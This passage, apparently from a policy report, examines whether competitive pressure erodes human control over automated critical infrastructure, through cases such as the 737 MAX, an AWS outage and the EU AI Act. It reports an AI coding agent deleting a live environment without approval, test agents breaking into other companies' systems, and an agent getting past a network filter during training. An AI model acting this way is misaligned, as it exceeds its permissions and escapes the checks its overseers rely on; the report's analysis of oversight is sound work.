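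estimated effect of the sale = (0.6 − 1.0) − (0.8 − 1.0) = −0.2 incidents a year

The estimate is reliable only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the sales. Researchers have to assume this because nobody assigned the sales at random, though records from before the sales help them judge the assumption.

Hausman found that safety improved on several measures after the sales. In a shorter article, she wrote more cautiously that safety had not worsened and may have improved. Her explanation in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014) is that a plant in a competitive market earns nothing while shut down, so its managers have a strong interest in avoiding incidents. Competition can therefore encourage care when an accident stops production.

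Licensing may explain the result equally well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each control-room operator, sets the minimum crew and stations inspectors at the plants, whoever owns them. A new owner who ran a reactor with half the required crew would have broken the law. These rules can explain why competition did so little harm, since they made the cheapest ways to cut oversight illegal. They applied to both groups, though, so they can't explain why one improved more than the other. The study measures the effect of competition only under strict licensing and gives no estimate of what would happen without licensing.

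It also can't show whether the risk of a disaster rose. Suppose the chance of a severe accident were one in 10,000 per reactor per year and the new owners doubled it. Fifty reactors would then be expected to have 0.1 severe accidents over ten years instead of 0.05, a difference far too small to detect. Hausman (2014) added that the fleet was ageing and that some plants might face longer-run problems with profitability. Owners may behave quite differently when they are about to close a plant than when they are making money.

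This is still the best evidence against the claim that competition must erode safety, because it comes from the power industry and compares reactors that faced market prices with reactors that didn't. It applies best to utilities that, like the reactors, have regulators who set staffing levels and check them, and much less to a water company that can cut its night shift without anyone's approval.

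### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators also certify airliners strictly, but this did not keep pilots in control of the 737 MAX. In 2010, Boeing's rival Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines, and in 2011 American Airlines, long a Boeing customer, ordered it in large numbers. Boeing responded by putting new engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft.

The 737 MAX appealed to airlines largely because pilots who already flew the 737 would need little extra training. The US House transport committee's final report of September 2020 describes a contract in which Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Adding any new system important enough to require that training would therefore have cost Boeing money.

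The new engines were larger and sat further forward than the old model's, so the nose tended to rise more in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the tail to push the nose down. The original version relied on a single sensor to measure the wing's angle to the air and could act repeatedly if that sensor was wrong. During development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The US Justice Department later found that two of Boeing's technical pilots had concealed this extension from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decided on training. The group left MCAS out of its report, and the pilots' manuals and training contained no explanation of it.

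In October 2018 a faulty reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew had never heard of the system, and they fought it until the aircraft crashed. Boeing and the FAA then told pilots how to switch off the electric motor that moved the tail. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched it off, but they were flying too fast to turn the tail back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

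The Lion Air crew lacked knowledge, while the Ethiopian crew had some but lacked a usable way to recover. Neither crew had enough time. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted movement of the tail within about four seconds, but the House committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Before it flew again, the FAA required MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once per event. It also required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, about what the Southwest payment would total on 2,500 aircraft.

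MCAS involved no machine learning, but a vendor of control-room software has the same reason to promise that operators need no retraining after an update, and a utility has the same reason to believe it. The promise is even easier to make about a learned model, because a new version can behave differently while looking identical on the screen. A utility could guard against this by retesting operators after any change in what the software can do to the equipment, even if the vendor says they need no retraining.

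The FAA had the authority to demand training but didn't know enough about MCAS to use that authority, partly because it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, as US law allows. Strict licensing protects human control only if the regulator finds out what the automation does.

### One pilot in the cruise

Airlines have reduced cockpit crews before without any obvious loss of safety. Long-distance aircraft once carried navigators, radio operators and flight engineers as well as two pilots. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets without an engineer, and accident rates have fallen a long way since.

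The next proposal is to leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. Long flights now often carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns. An airline that needed only two would save a lot of money. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) cited the aviation industry's needs and advances in technology as reasons to study the idea. It required that flying with one pilot in the cruise be at least as safe as flying with two.

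The EASA-commissioned research, which included a final risk assessment by Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), ended in June 2025 without meeting that test. It concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpit designs (quoted in AIN, 2025). The risks included a pilot falling ill, fatigue, drowsiness and having no colleague to check for mistakes, according to *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (AFM.aero, 2025).

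EASA has paused its work on new rules for single-pilot operations, though some headlines suggest a ban. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that before EASA reconsiders, it wants cockpits to have automatic safety backups and systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats. In July 2025, AFM.aero (2025) expected Airbus to continue its own research. Two pilots remain the rule, but so does the pressure to change it.

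Pilots' unions opposed the change, and African Pilot describes criticism that commercial motives drove it. The unions also have jobs to protect, so their opposition is weak evidence about safety. EASA's finding is stronger evidence, but it shows only that equal safety hasn't been demonstrated with one pilot, not that one pilot would be more dangerous. EASA's rules put the burden of proof on those who want to remove the second pilot.

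A utility considering a single operator on the night shift faces almost exactly the risks on this list. A lone operator can fall ill or fall asleep, and nobody else is there to notice a misread alarm. The answer could reasonably differ from that for an aircraft over the ocean, because a waterworks may have hours to find a replacement. But few utilities have to show that one operator is as safe as two before they remove the second.

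### An AI agent at Amazon Web Services

Cloud companies are closer to the subject because they run critical infrastructure themselves and already let AI agents work on it. AWS, the largest of them, also sells such agents, so it has a commercial reason to use them visibly. It aims to have 80% of its developers use AI for coding at least once a week, Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*. In 2025, some Amazon engineers told the New York Times that managers had shortened deadlines and that some teams had shrunk by half but were still expected to produce as much, according to TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*.

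In December 2025 an AWS service failed in part of mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to Reuters' summary of the report. A senior employee quoted by The Decoder said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

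Amazon disputes much of this. It blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It also says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that the agent deleted anything.

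The two accounts differ less on human oversight than they seem to. According to Jacobs, Amazon says the engineer had broader permissions than expected. If the Financial Times is right, the agent then used those permissions without anyone approving the step. A person could have done the same damage, as Amazon says, but overly broad permissions are more dangerous when an agent has them, because most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live system and an agent looking for the quickest repair may not.

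Amazon tightened approval afterwards. Its new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Jacobs adds that staff received extra training in the AI tools. The company insists that it acted to learn from the event and that the effects were small.

A second dispute, in March 2026, makes it harder to tell how far the new approvals go. Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept customers from checking out for about six hours. Fortune (2026) reported, citing an internal email, that Amazon planned to have senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before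 the meeting that discussed it. The executive in charge also wrote about adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

Amazon replied that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI were false, that the incidents did not involve AWS and that AI-written code caused none of them. In one case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This was a failure of advisory AI, and it happened only because a person acted on the advice. Amazon has confirmed the peer review at AWS but denies the reported wider sign-off rule.

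Since then Amazon has expanded its use of agents. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) says that thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line of a new product. In December 2026, *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) reported that a single engineer on the Kiro team may have as many as 50 agents running at once. If each agent produced one change an hour, an engineer who did nothing but review them would have 72 seconds for each change.

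The team responds by planning the work in advance and scrutinising decisions more closely the harder they are to undo. Kathy Kam, who leads its engineering, calls reversible decisions "two-way doors", such as an optional add-on, and hard-to-reverse ones "one-way doors", such as the way Kiro stores memory, on which customers come to rely. The firm is under heavy competitive pressure, so its use of this criterion suggests that sensible limits can survive such pressure. However, the examples concern product design, and a decision that looks reversible may not be if the software can delete a live system while carrying it out.

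Amazon also changed what it rewards. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company's revised guidelines for engineers put customer results ahead of how much AI the engineers use. That removes one reason to use an agent for unsuitable work, although speed is still a reason to use one.

The December incident is evidence of how quickly even a firm with excellent engineers and plenty of money can hand over an action to an AI agent without a second check. It also shows that a firm can restore the check without a regulator's order. It is poor evidence of how dangerous AI agents are, because the damage was slight. A cloud company can rebuild a deleted environment in hours, but a utility that learned the same lesson from a drained reservoir would suffer much greater losses.

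### AI developers' promises to pause

AI developers have made the most explicit promises about putting safety ahead of competition. Anthropic had pledged to pause developing its models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

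This is nearly what the worked model of two rival firms would predict, since a firm that pauses alone falls behind while its rivals carry on. Anthropic could reply that a pause by the most cautious developer does little good if a less cautious one takes its place. Even if that is true, the new condition makes the pledge weakest when competition is closest, which is also when a firm is under the most pressure to skimp on safety.

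Later, however, two AI developers paused some of their work. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The company said in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

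In September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models in which the models used tools. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Rivals went ahead with their own models, with Anthropic launching one on 22 September and Google announcing one on 30 September.

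These pauses count against the strongest version of the objection, that a firm in a race can't stop. OpenAI stopped more than once while its competitors were releasing models. But every training pause followed an incident, and the firms themselves chose what to pause and when to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, six days later. The shelved release is more encouraging because OpenAI acted on a test result before customers had the model.

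The firms also had self-interested reasons to pause. An agent that breaks into other companies exposes its developer to lawsuits and investigations, and a developer that can't control its agents may not want to keep training them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September for embedded outside evaluators and for industry coordination on the pace of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to match the commitment on evaluators. Both men seem to think individual pauses are not enough.

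Unlike utilities, AI developers can stop their work, such as training a model, without cutting off anyone's water. Their record matters to utilities mostly because they supply the models. A developer can rewrite a voluntary policy between two versions of a product, so a utility that relies on such a policy should write it into the contract. The utility should also expect that a developer might withdraw a model for good safety reasons, perhaps within hours, leaving it to rely on its manual fallback.

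### Why oversight held in some cases

The strength of competition doesn't distinguish the good cases from the bad ones. Reactor owners faced more competition after the sales and kept their crews, while Boeing had only one serious rival and left its pilots uninformed. The size of the eventual loss doesn't distinguish them either, because Knight and Boeing both paid heavily for their mistakes.

Oversight held best where someone outside the firm had to agree before people gave up control, understood the change well enough to judge it, and could refuse until the firm proved its case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and EASA were in that position. The FAA could refuse but lacked the facts about MCAS. Knight broke an SEC rule, but nobody outside the firm checked its router before it started trading. By most accounts, AWS and the AI developers made the decision themselves.

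The timing of EASA's ruling probably also matters, because airlines had not yet made the change. Two-pilot cockpits work, and airlines could keep them without hiring anyone. On the exchanges, people had already lost control of live decisions by the time of the flash crash, and regulators imposed automatic limits without seriously trying to restore that control. A regulator who waits until a utility has dismissed its night shift will likewise find that more automation is the cheapest remedy.

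Six cases can't establish a rule, especially since investigators write reports about disasters rather than quiet successes. Many firms may have kept good oversight under competition without any regulator. But the pattern does fit the details of what went wrong. An informed outsider with the power to delay could have asked Knight what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or Boeing what would happen if the sensor was wrong, and both questions were easy to answer beforehand.

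## What do the rules require, and can they withstand competition?

An outsider can delay a risky change only if a law allows it, and few laws do for AI in critical infrastructure. Some of the rules that do apply require a utility to provide evidence that people can run the system, while others require little more than a responsible person and a written policy.

### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer, usually the utility.

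Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, overrule it, and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. The oversight measures can include built-in constraints that the system can't override. The law therefore allows controls to be set in advance, which fast equipment needs.

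Article 26 requires a deployer, such as a utility, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The utility must suspend the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That may be too short to investigate a wrong protection setting, which can stay hidden for years.

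Together the two articles cover four of the five tests for a utility described earlier: knowledge, competence, authority and a usable stop. They don't cover the fifth, time. An operator who needs a minute to respond to a three-second fault could meet every requirement in the articles, unless a regulator decides that such oversight isn't "effective". Neither article requires anyone to press the stop button on the real plant or to run the service without the AI. Article 15 only lists backup plans as one way to make a system robust. A separate EU directive requires critical entities to plan for business continuity, but it does not specifically mention the loss of an AI system.

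The Act also gives no outsider the power to block a system before a utility installs it. Providers of infrastructure AI assess their own products. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that, among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body. Authorities can investigate later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but by then the utility may already depend on the system.

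Article 27 requires public bodies and private firms that provide public services to assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights, but it exempts systems used in critical infrastructure. A utility that used AI to choose which districts lose power would not have to make this assessment, even though that choice is more about fairness than engineering.

### Which systems does the AI Act leave out?

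The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would apply these duties narrowly. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) identifies three conditions that a system must meet to be high-risk: it must be a safety component, serve one of the listed sectors, and be used by an organisation that a government has designated as a "critical entity". The same pump controller could therefore be high-risk in a large city and exempt in a small town, where fewer staff probably work at night.

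Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. For example, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classifies AI that adjusts traffic lights or acts as a pressure sensor in a water network as high-risk, but not AI that forecasts demand on the grid or predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance.

The difficult case is an active AI that runs a town's pumps to save electricity. The amended Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or one whose failure endangers people or property. An AI that could drain the water tank seems to meet the second part. But the recitals say a system intended solely to optimise performance has no safety function, and the provider decides what the system is intended for. The draft guidelines exclude optimisation tools that do not themselves protect anything. A vendor could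 therefore argue that the pressure sensor is high-risk but the software driving the pumps is not.

Advisory AI is mostly exempt too. In one example from the European Commission, a tool that warns a grid control room of a coming outage is exempt partly because a false warning would not cause an outage. This reasoning covers false alarms but not missed ones, and missing alarms were what mattered in Ohio in 2003. In another example, the Commission accepts that a faulty forecast of imbalance between supply and demand could affect grid stability, but treats such forecasts as exempt because it sees no direct link between the system and the potential harm.

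The Commission also exempts the outage-warning tool partly because it only gives operators more options and doesn't act by itself. In effect, the tool is exempt from rules that would help operators supervise it partly because operators still decide what to do. Article 14's provision on automation bias is particularly concerned with systems that make recommendations, but it wouldn't apply to most of the control-room assistants that make them.

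The draft also excludes some tools because the service can run without them. That may no longer be true ten years after a utility buys the tool, if the utility has fewer operators and has sold its spare capacity. Regulators would have to repeat the classification as dependence on the tool grows. The Commission accepted comments on the draft until 23 June 2026, so the final guidelines may classify tools differently.

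### Sixteen more months

These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The lawmakers justified the delay by saying that the technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, which would have made compliance unreasonably expensive. The Reuters article *Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027 in 'digital Omnibus' proposal* (Mukherjee and Meijer, 2025) also gives political reasons, reporting that the Commission wanted to cut red tape, head off criticism from large technology companies and make Europe more competitive.

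Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but wanted bolder changes. The European consumer organisation BEUC called the proposal deregulation that almost exclusively benefited those companies. The EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the original date for some duties, such as transparency, according to AZOP's *Joint Opinion on the European Commission's Proposal*. The digital rights network EDRi objected to the precedent. Its *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) argues that if lawmakers can reopen a law before it applies, powerful companies can use the waiting period as a second chance to weaken it.

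The lack of finished standards partly justifies the delay, because "effective" oversight is hard to design for or inspect until somebody says how to measure it. Sharma and Pursiainen regard international standards as more precise than the Act on this point, and cite one that covers whether people can observe a system, take control of it and verify that they can. But the duty to assign trained people with authority needs no technical standard, so lawmakers could have kept its original date. Late standards also don't explain why the same amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component.

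The exemption for systems already in use may matter more than the sixteen-month delay. The duties won't apply to a system in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly, and the recitals extend this exemption to later copies of the same model. A vendor that installs its first pump controller in November 2027 could still be selling the unchanged design in 2035 without meeting Article 14. If it improved the operator's controls in 2029, that might count as a significant change and trigger all the duties, so the exemption gives vendors a reason not to change old designs. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which should include those at some city waterworks.

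### Certified operators on the American grid

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its high-voltage grid has had binding rules on human control for almost twenty years. Congress authorised them in 2005, after the 2003 blackout that began in Ohio. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, writes and enforces the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards became mandatory in 2007, and a violation can bring a fine of more than $1 million a day. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout that began after an engineer disabled protective relays while looking for a fault.

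The people who run the transmission grid in real time must hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by passing an exam. Their company must act to keep the grid reliable, cutting off customers if necessary. It must have a device that warns operators when the alarm system has failed, which FirstEnergy's operators did not have in 2003. It must also test its backup control arrangements every year by running on them for at least two hours. An auditor can ask for the test results, so these rules require working control.

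NERC wrote its rules with conventional software in mind. The backup control room might run the same AI as the main one, so a utility could pass every annual test without finding out whether its staff can manage without the AI. *AI in the Control Room*, a blog post from HSI, a company that sells training, says that NERC's security standards did not anticipate AI that keeps learning or changes often. It lists questions that utilities should settle, including who approves a model for use in operations and how staff track its updates.

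The standards cover the high-voltage grid but not most local power lines, and American water utilities have no equivalent standards. Federal guidance on AI, including the joint guidance of December 2025, is voluntary.

### Montana removes a shutdown duty

Montana came close to requiring working control over AI in infrastructure. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects private computing from state restrictions, but the bill also contained a section on infrastructure that an AI controls "in whole or in part". The original wording, still visible in the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), would have required a firm to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. The firm would also have needed a plan for running the facility without the AI, which it had to review and test every year.

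Montana lawmakers removed the shutdown requirement by amendment, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The enacted clause, the Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires a firm using such a system to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, but only after deploying the system. A plan the firm has already prepared under federal requirements is enough. The clause requires no test and sets no penalty.

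Even the remaining duty is narrow. It applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term that the Montana Legislature's *Definitions* (2025) does not list. *Definitions* also excludes tools that give information or recommendations in ordinary language, if they have an acceptable use policy that prohibits unlawful content. A control-room assistant that recommends a switching step could easily be excluded.

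The amendment may also make a stricter rule harder to adopt later. The Act requires any state restriction on computing to serve a compelling public interest by the least restrictive means. The original bill listed the ability to shut down an AI as an example of such an interest, but lawmakers replaced that example with having a risk management policy. The list is open-ended, so a regulator could still defend a shutdown rule, but would have to argue that it serves a compelling interest without relying on the list.

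### Reactor crews and South Korea's new law

The strictest American rules on human control apply to nuclear reactors. At a site with a single operating reactor, each shift must include at least four people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. One must be at the controls at all times, and a senior operator must be in the control room. Operators must pass an operating test every year to keep their licences.

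The Commission has begun to accept smaller crews for new designs. In 2021, after simulator tests, it approved NuScale's plan to run up to twelve small reactors from one control room with three licensed operators. A rule it proposed in October 2024 would let owners of new reactor types justify their crew size with analysis and testing instead of following a fixed table. Under the same rule, operators would no longer need individual licences at plants that stay safe without human action. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission to revise its regulations as a whole within 18 months, partly to speed up licensing.

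Smaller crews do not necessarily reduce human control. If a reactor can cool itself for days after a fault, its operators have far more time to respond than those at an older plant, so fewer of them may be needed. But it matters whether the owner still has to prove that a smaller crew is enough, for example through a simulator test with three operators. A deadline for rewriting every regulation could put pressure on the people who judge that evidence.

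South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's law and covers "high-impact" AI in areas including energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities. Firms must manage the risks, arrange for people to supervise the system, and keep documents showing they have done both. The Act doesn't require a drill or define how well the supervision has to work. The highest administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. In the earlier illustration, one control-room desk cost about $880,000 a year, so a firm that cared only about money would not keep the desk just to avoid the fine.

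| Rule | What people must have | Must anyone test it in operation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | A trained overseer who can overrule and stop the AI | No |
| US grid standards | Certified operators, monitored alarms and a backup control room | Yes, but not with the AI removed |
| US reactor rules | A licensed crew on every shift | Yes, each operator every year |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | A risk management policy | No |
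| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Human supervision, with documents to show it | No |

The rules that require working control are old ones about operators, while the new ones about AI mostly require a responsible person and documents. One reason may be that Congress and the Commission tightened their rules after the 2003 blackout and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and nobody has yet had to explain a blackout caused by AI.

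### Binding every rival

In the earlier model of two telecoms firms, a rule binding both firms kept oversight in place as long as the fine for breaking it was more than $5 million. At NERC's maximum rate, fines would reach that amount within a week, but regulators usually settle for much less.

The AI Act covers foreign providers whose systems' output is used in the EU, so a vendor can't escape the rules by moving its headquarters. But the Act exempts older products, so a firm that enters the market in 2028 has to meet costs that an established competitor avoids. The exemption for utilities that are not designated critical entities matters less for competition, because water companies seldom compete for customers, but it leaves the residents they serve with less protection.

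A common rule does not remove a monopoly's incentive to cut costs. If the rule is weak, every water company could comply with it and still run its night shift with one tired operator.

### Paying for people who rarely act

For monopolies, much depends on how the regulator sets prices. Many American utilities may charge customers for their running costs and also earn a return on the money they invest in equipment. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962 that this can favour equipment over staff. Suppose a utility buys an AI system for $5 million, its investors require a return of 6%, and the regulator allows 9% (illustrative figures). In the first year it earns:

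extra profit = $5,000,000 × (9% − 6%) = $150,000

The utility earns nothing extra on the $880,000 it pays its operators, because customers only reimburse it. It may therefore prefer the AI even if the AI saves customers no money. Attempts to measure this effect have given mixed results, and regulators can refuse to let a utility charge for wasteful investments. Still, letting a utility recover its operators' wages may not make it want to keep the operators.

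Under a fixed price, the pressure is more direct, because the firm keeps whatever it saves on wages. A regulator could address both problems by setting a separate allowance for control-room staff and drills and requiring the firm to refund any unspent money to customers. FERC set a partial precedent in 2023, when it allowed utilities to earn a return on some voluntary cybersecurity measures, including certain running costs.

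An allowance of this kind eases the pressure to cut costs, but it can also pay for staff who aren't needed. If tests showed that a task was safer without human approval, the regulator should be able to redirect the money to maintaining the fallback.

### Who pays for a blackout?

Liability can counter competitive pressure by making a firm pay for more of the harm it causes, but in practice the law often shields utilities. During New York's 1977 blackout, a 77-year-old man fell on unlit stairs in his apartment building. The courts had already found the power company, Con Edison, grossly negligent. But in 1985 the state's highest court ruled that it owed him nothing, because the landlord was the customer for the electricity on the stairs. The judges feared that claims from everyone in the city would be unmanageable.

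Their fear was reasonable, since a utility that went bankrupt after every blackout could not serve its customers. But the ruling left the external cost with the injured man. By contrast, a revised EU directive requires makers of software, including AI, to compensate people for injury or property damage caused by a defect, without proof of negligence. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers harm to individuals but not a factory's lost production, so others would still bear much of the cost of a blackout.

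Insurance can spread losses that would bankrupt one firm. American reactor owners must buy private insurance and also commit to pay more than $150 million per reactor towards damage from a serious accident at any plant in the country, so a badly run plant is a financial risk to every owner. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, the owners set up an institute that inspects their plants and compares their performance. They had other reasons, including fear of tighter regulation, but shared liability gives them a lasting interest in how safely their rivals operate.

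An insurer must estimate the risk to set a fair premium, but it has few accidents involving AI in infrastructure to learn from. It could start by asking for drill results. A utility that restored pumping within two and a half hours in a drill, and whose tank lasts eight hours, is a better risk than one that has never run one.

Knight Capital's losses showed that liability won't influence managers who never imagine the accident, so somebody has to make them test for it.

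### Drills, audits and near misses

Auditors find documents easier to check than abilities, because they can confirm that a policy exists, but people can disagree about what counts as passing a drill. A regulator under pressure to finish its inspections will therefore tend to rely increasingly on documents, and firms will tend to let it because documents are cheaper.

A regulator can also learn more from drills than any single utility can. A utility that succeeds in twelve drills could still have a fallback that fails about 22% of the time. If fifty similar utilities each held four comparable drills in a year and all 200 succeeded, their average failure rate would very probably be below 1.5%. The regulator could then concentrate on the utilities whose margins were shrinking. New York's order that utilities list their uses of AI could grow into a system for pooling drill results, but an inventory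 alone doesn't measure what a utility's staff can do.

Drills relieve two pressures by exposing the gradual weakening that cost-cutting produces and by letting a firm trust that its rival isn't secretly cheating. Both benefits depend on outsiders observing at least some drills and on the firm not choosing every date.

Incident reporting corrects the judgment of managers who underestimate a risk because nothing has happened yet. Suppose each firm has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and ten near misses occur for every accident. One firm sees a near miss about once in ten years and may dismiss it as bad luck. Five hundred firms that share their reports see about fifty a year. Aviation has worked this way since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports from American pilots in exchange for some protection from penalties.

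The AI Act is weak on near misses. It defines a disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if the disruption is "serious and irreversible". Engineers can reverse nearly every blackout, usually within a day. A blackout that killed or seriously injured someone would count on other grounds, but an incident in which an AI almost caused a blackout would not.

Shared reports also help against attackers, who may use a method on one waterworks in the morning and on another by the afternoon. The other measures discussed here do little against attackers who work at machine speed. A rule on drills should therefore leave utilities free to authorise narrow automatic defences in advance.

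### Do governments compete too?

All of these supports depend on a government willing to keep them. The objection is that governments also compete, for investment and technological leadership, and will loosen their rules for the same reasons firms drop their checks. There is good evidence for this objection. The preamble to Montana's bill refers to keeping "a competitive edge over adversarial nations". Reuters named competitiveness among the reasons for the EU's delay, and EDRi warned of a race to the bottom in digital regulation. Pendleton and colleagues write that the United States combines a reflexive opposition to regulation with a widespread desire to secure its technological dominance.

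The usual reply is that a water system can't move to another state to avoid a rule. Montana could require its waterworks to test their manual fallback every year without losing any of them. New York ordered its utilities to disclose their AI without waiting for other states, and those utilities couldn't leave either.

The reply is right that pipes can't move, but much of what is attached to them can. A utility could hand its control room to a contractor in another country, so the rule has to apply to whoever runs the service, wherever they are. Large customers such as data centres can choose a state with cheaper or more plentiful power. Electricity also crosses borders. The 2003 blackout began in Ohio and reached Ontario, so even a careful province can be harmed by a neighbour's carelessness. NERC's standards address this by covering the connected grid in the United States and most of Canada.

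Infrastructure rules can also lose the protection that comes from covering industries that can't relocate if they are part of a broader law. The AI Act's duties for waterworks are on the same list as those for software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Lawmakers worried about Europe's competitiveness postponed the whole list, including the duties for infrastructure. If the oversight duties had been in grid codes and water permits, technology companies would have had less reason to lobby against them, and a threat to leave would have meant little.

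A rule in the right place can fail even when governments aren't competing with each other. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states sued, and two water-industry associations joined them, objecting to the cost and arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority. A court suspended the requirement, and the agency withdrew it in October. The following month, attackers got into the pumping station at Aliquippa through a controller that still had its factory password.

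The opponents complained about money and legal authority, and no waterworks had threatened to move. The grid standards had less trouble on both counts because Congress had passed a law specifically to authorise them, and most power companies could add the cost to regulated prices spread over a great many customers. A water system that serves a few thousand people has far fewer customers to share the cost, so a rule requiring it to keep trained operators would probably need public money as well.
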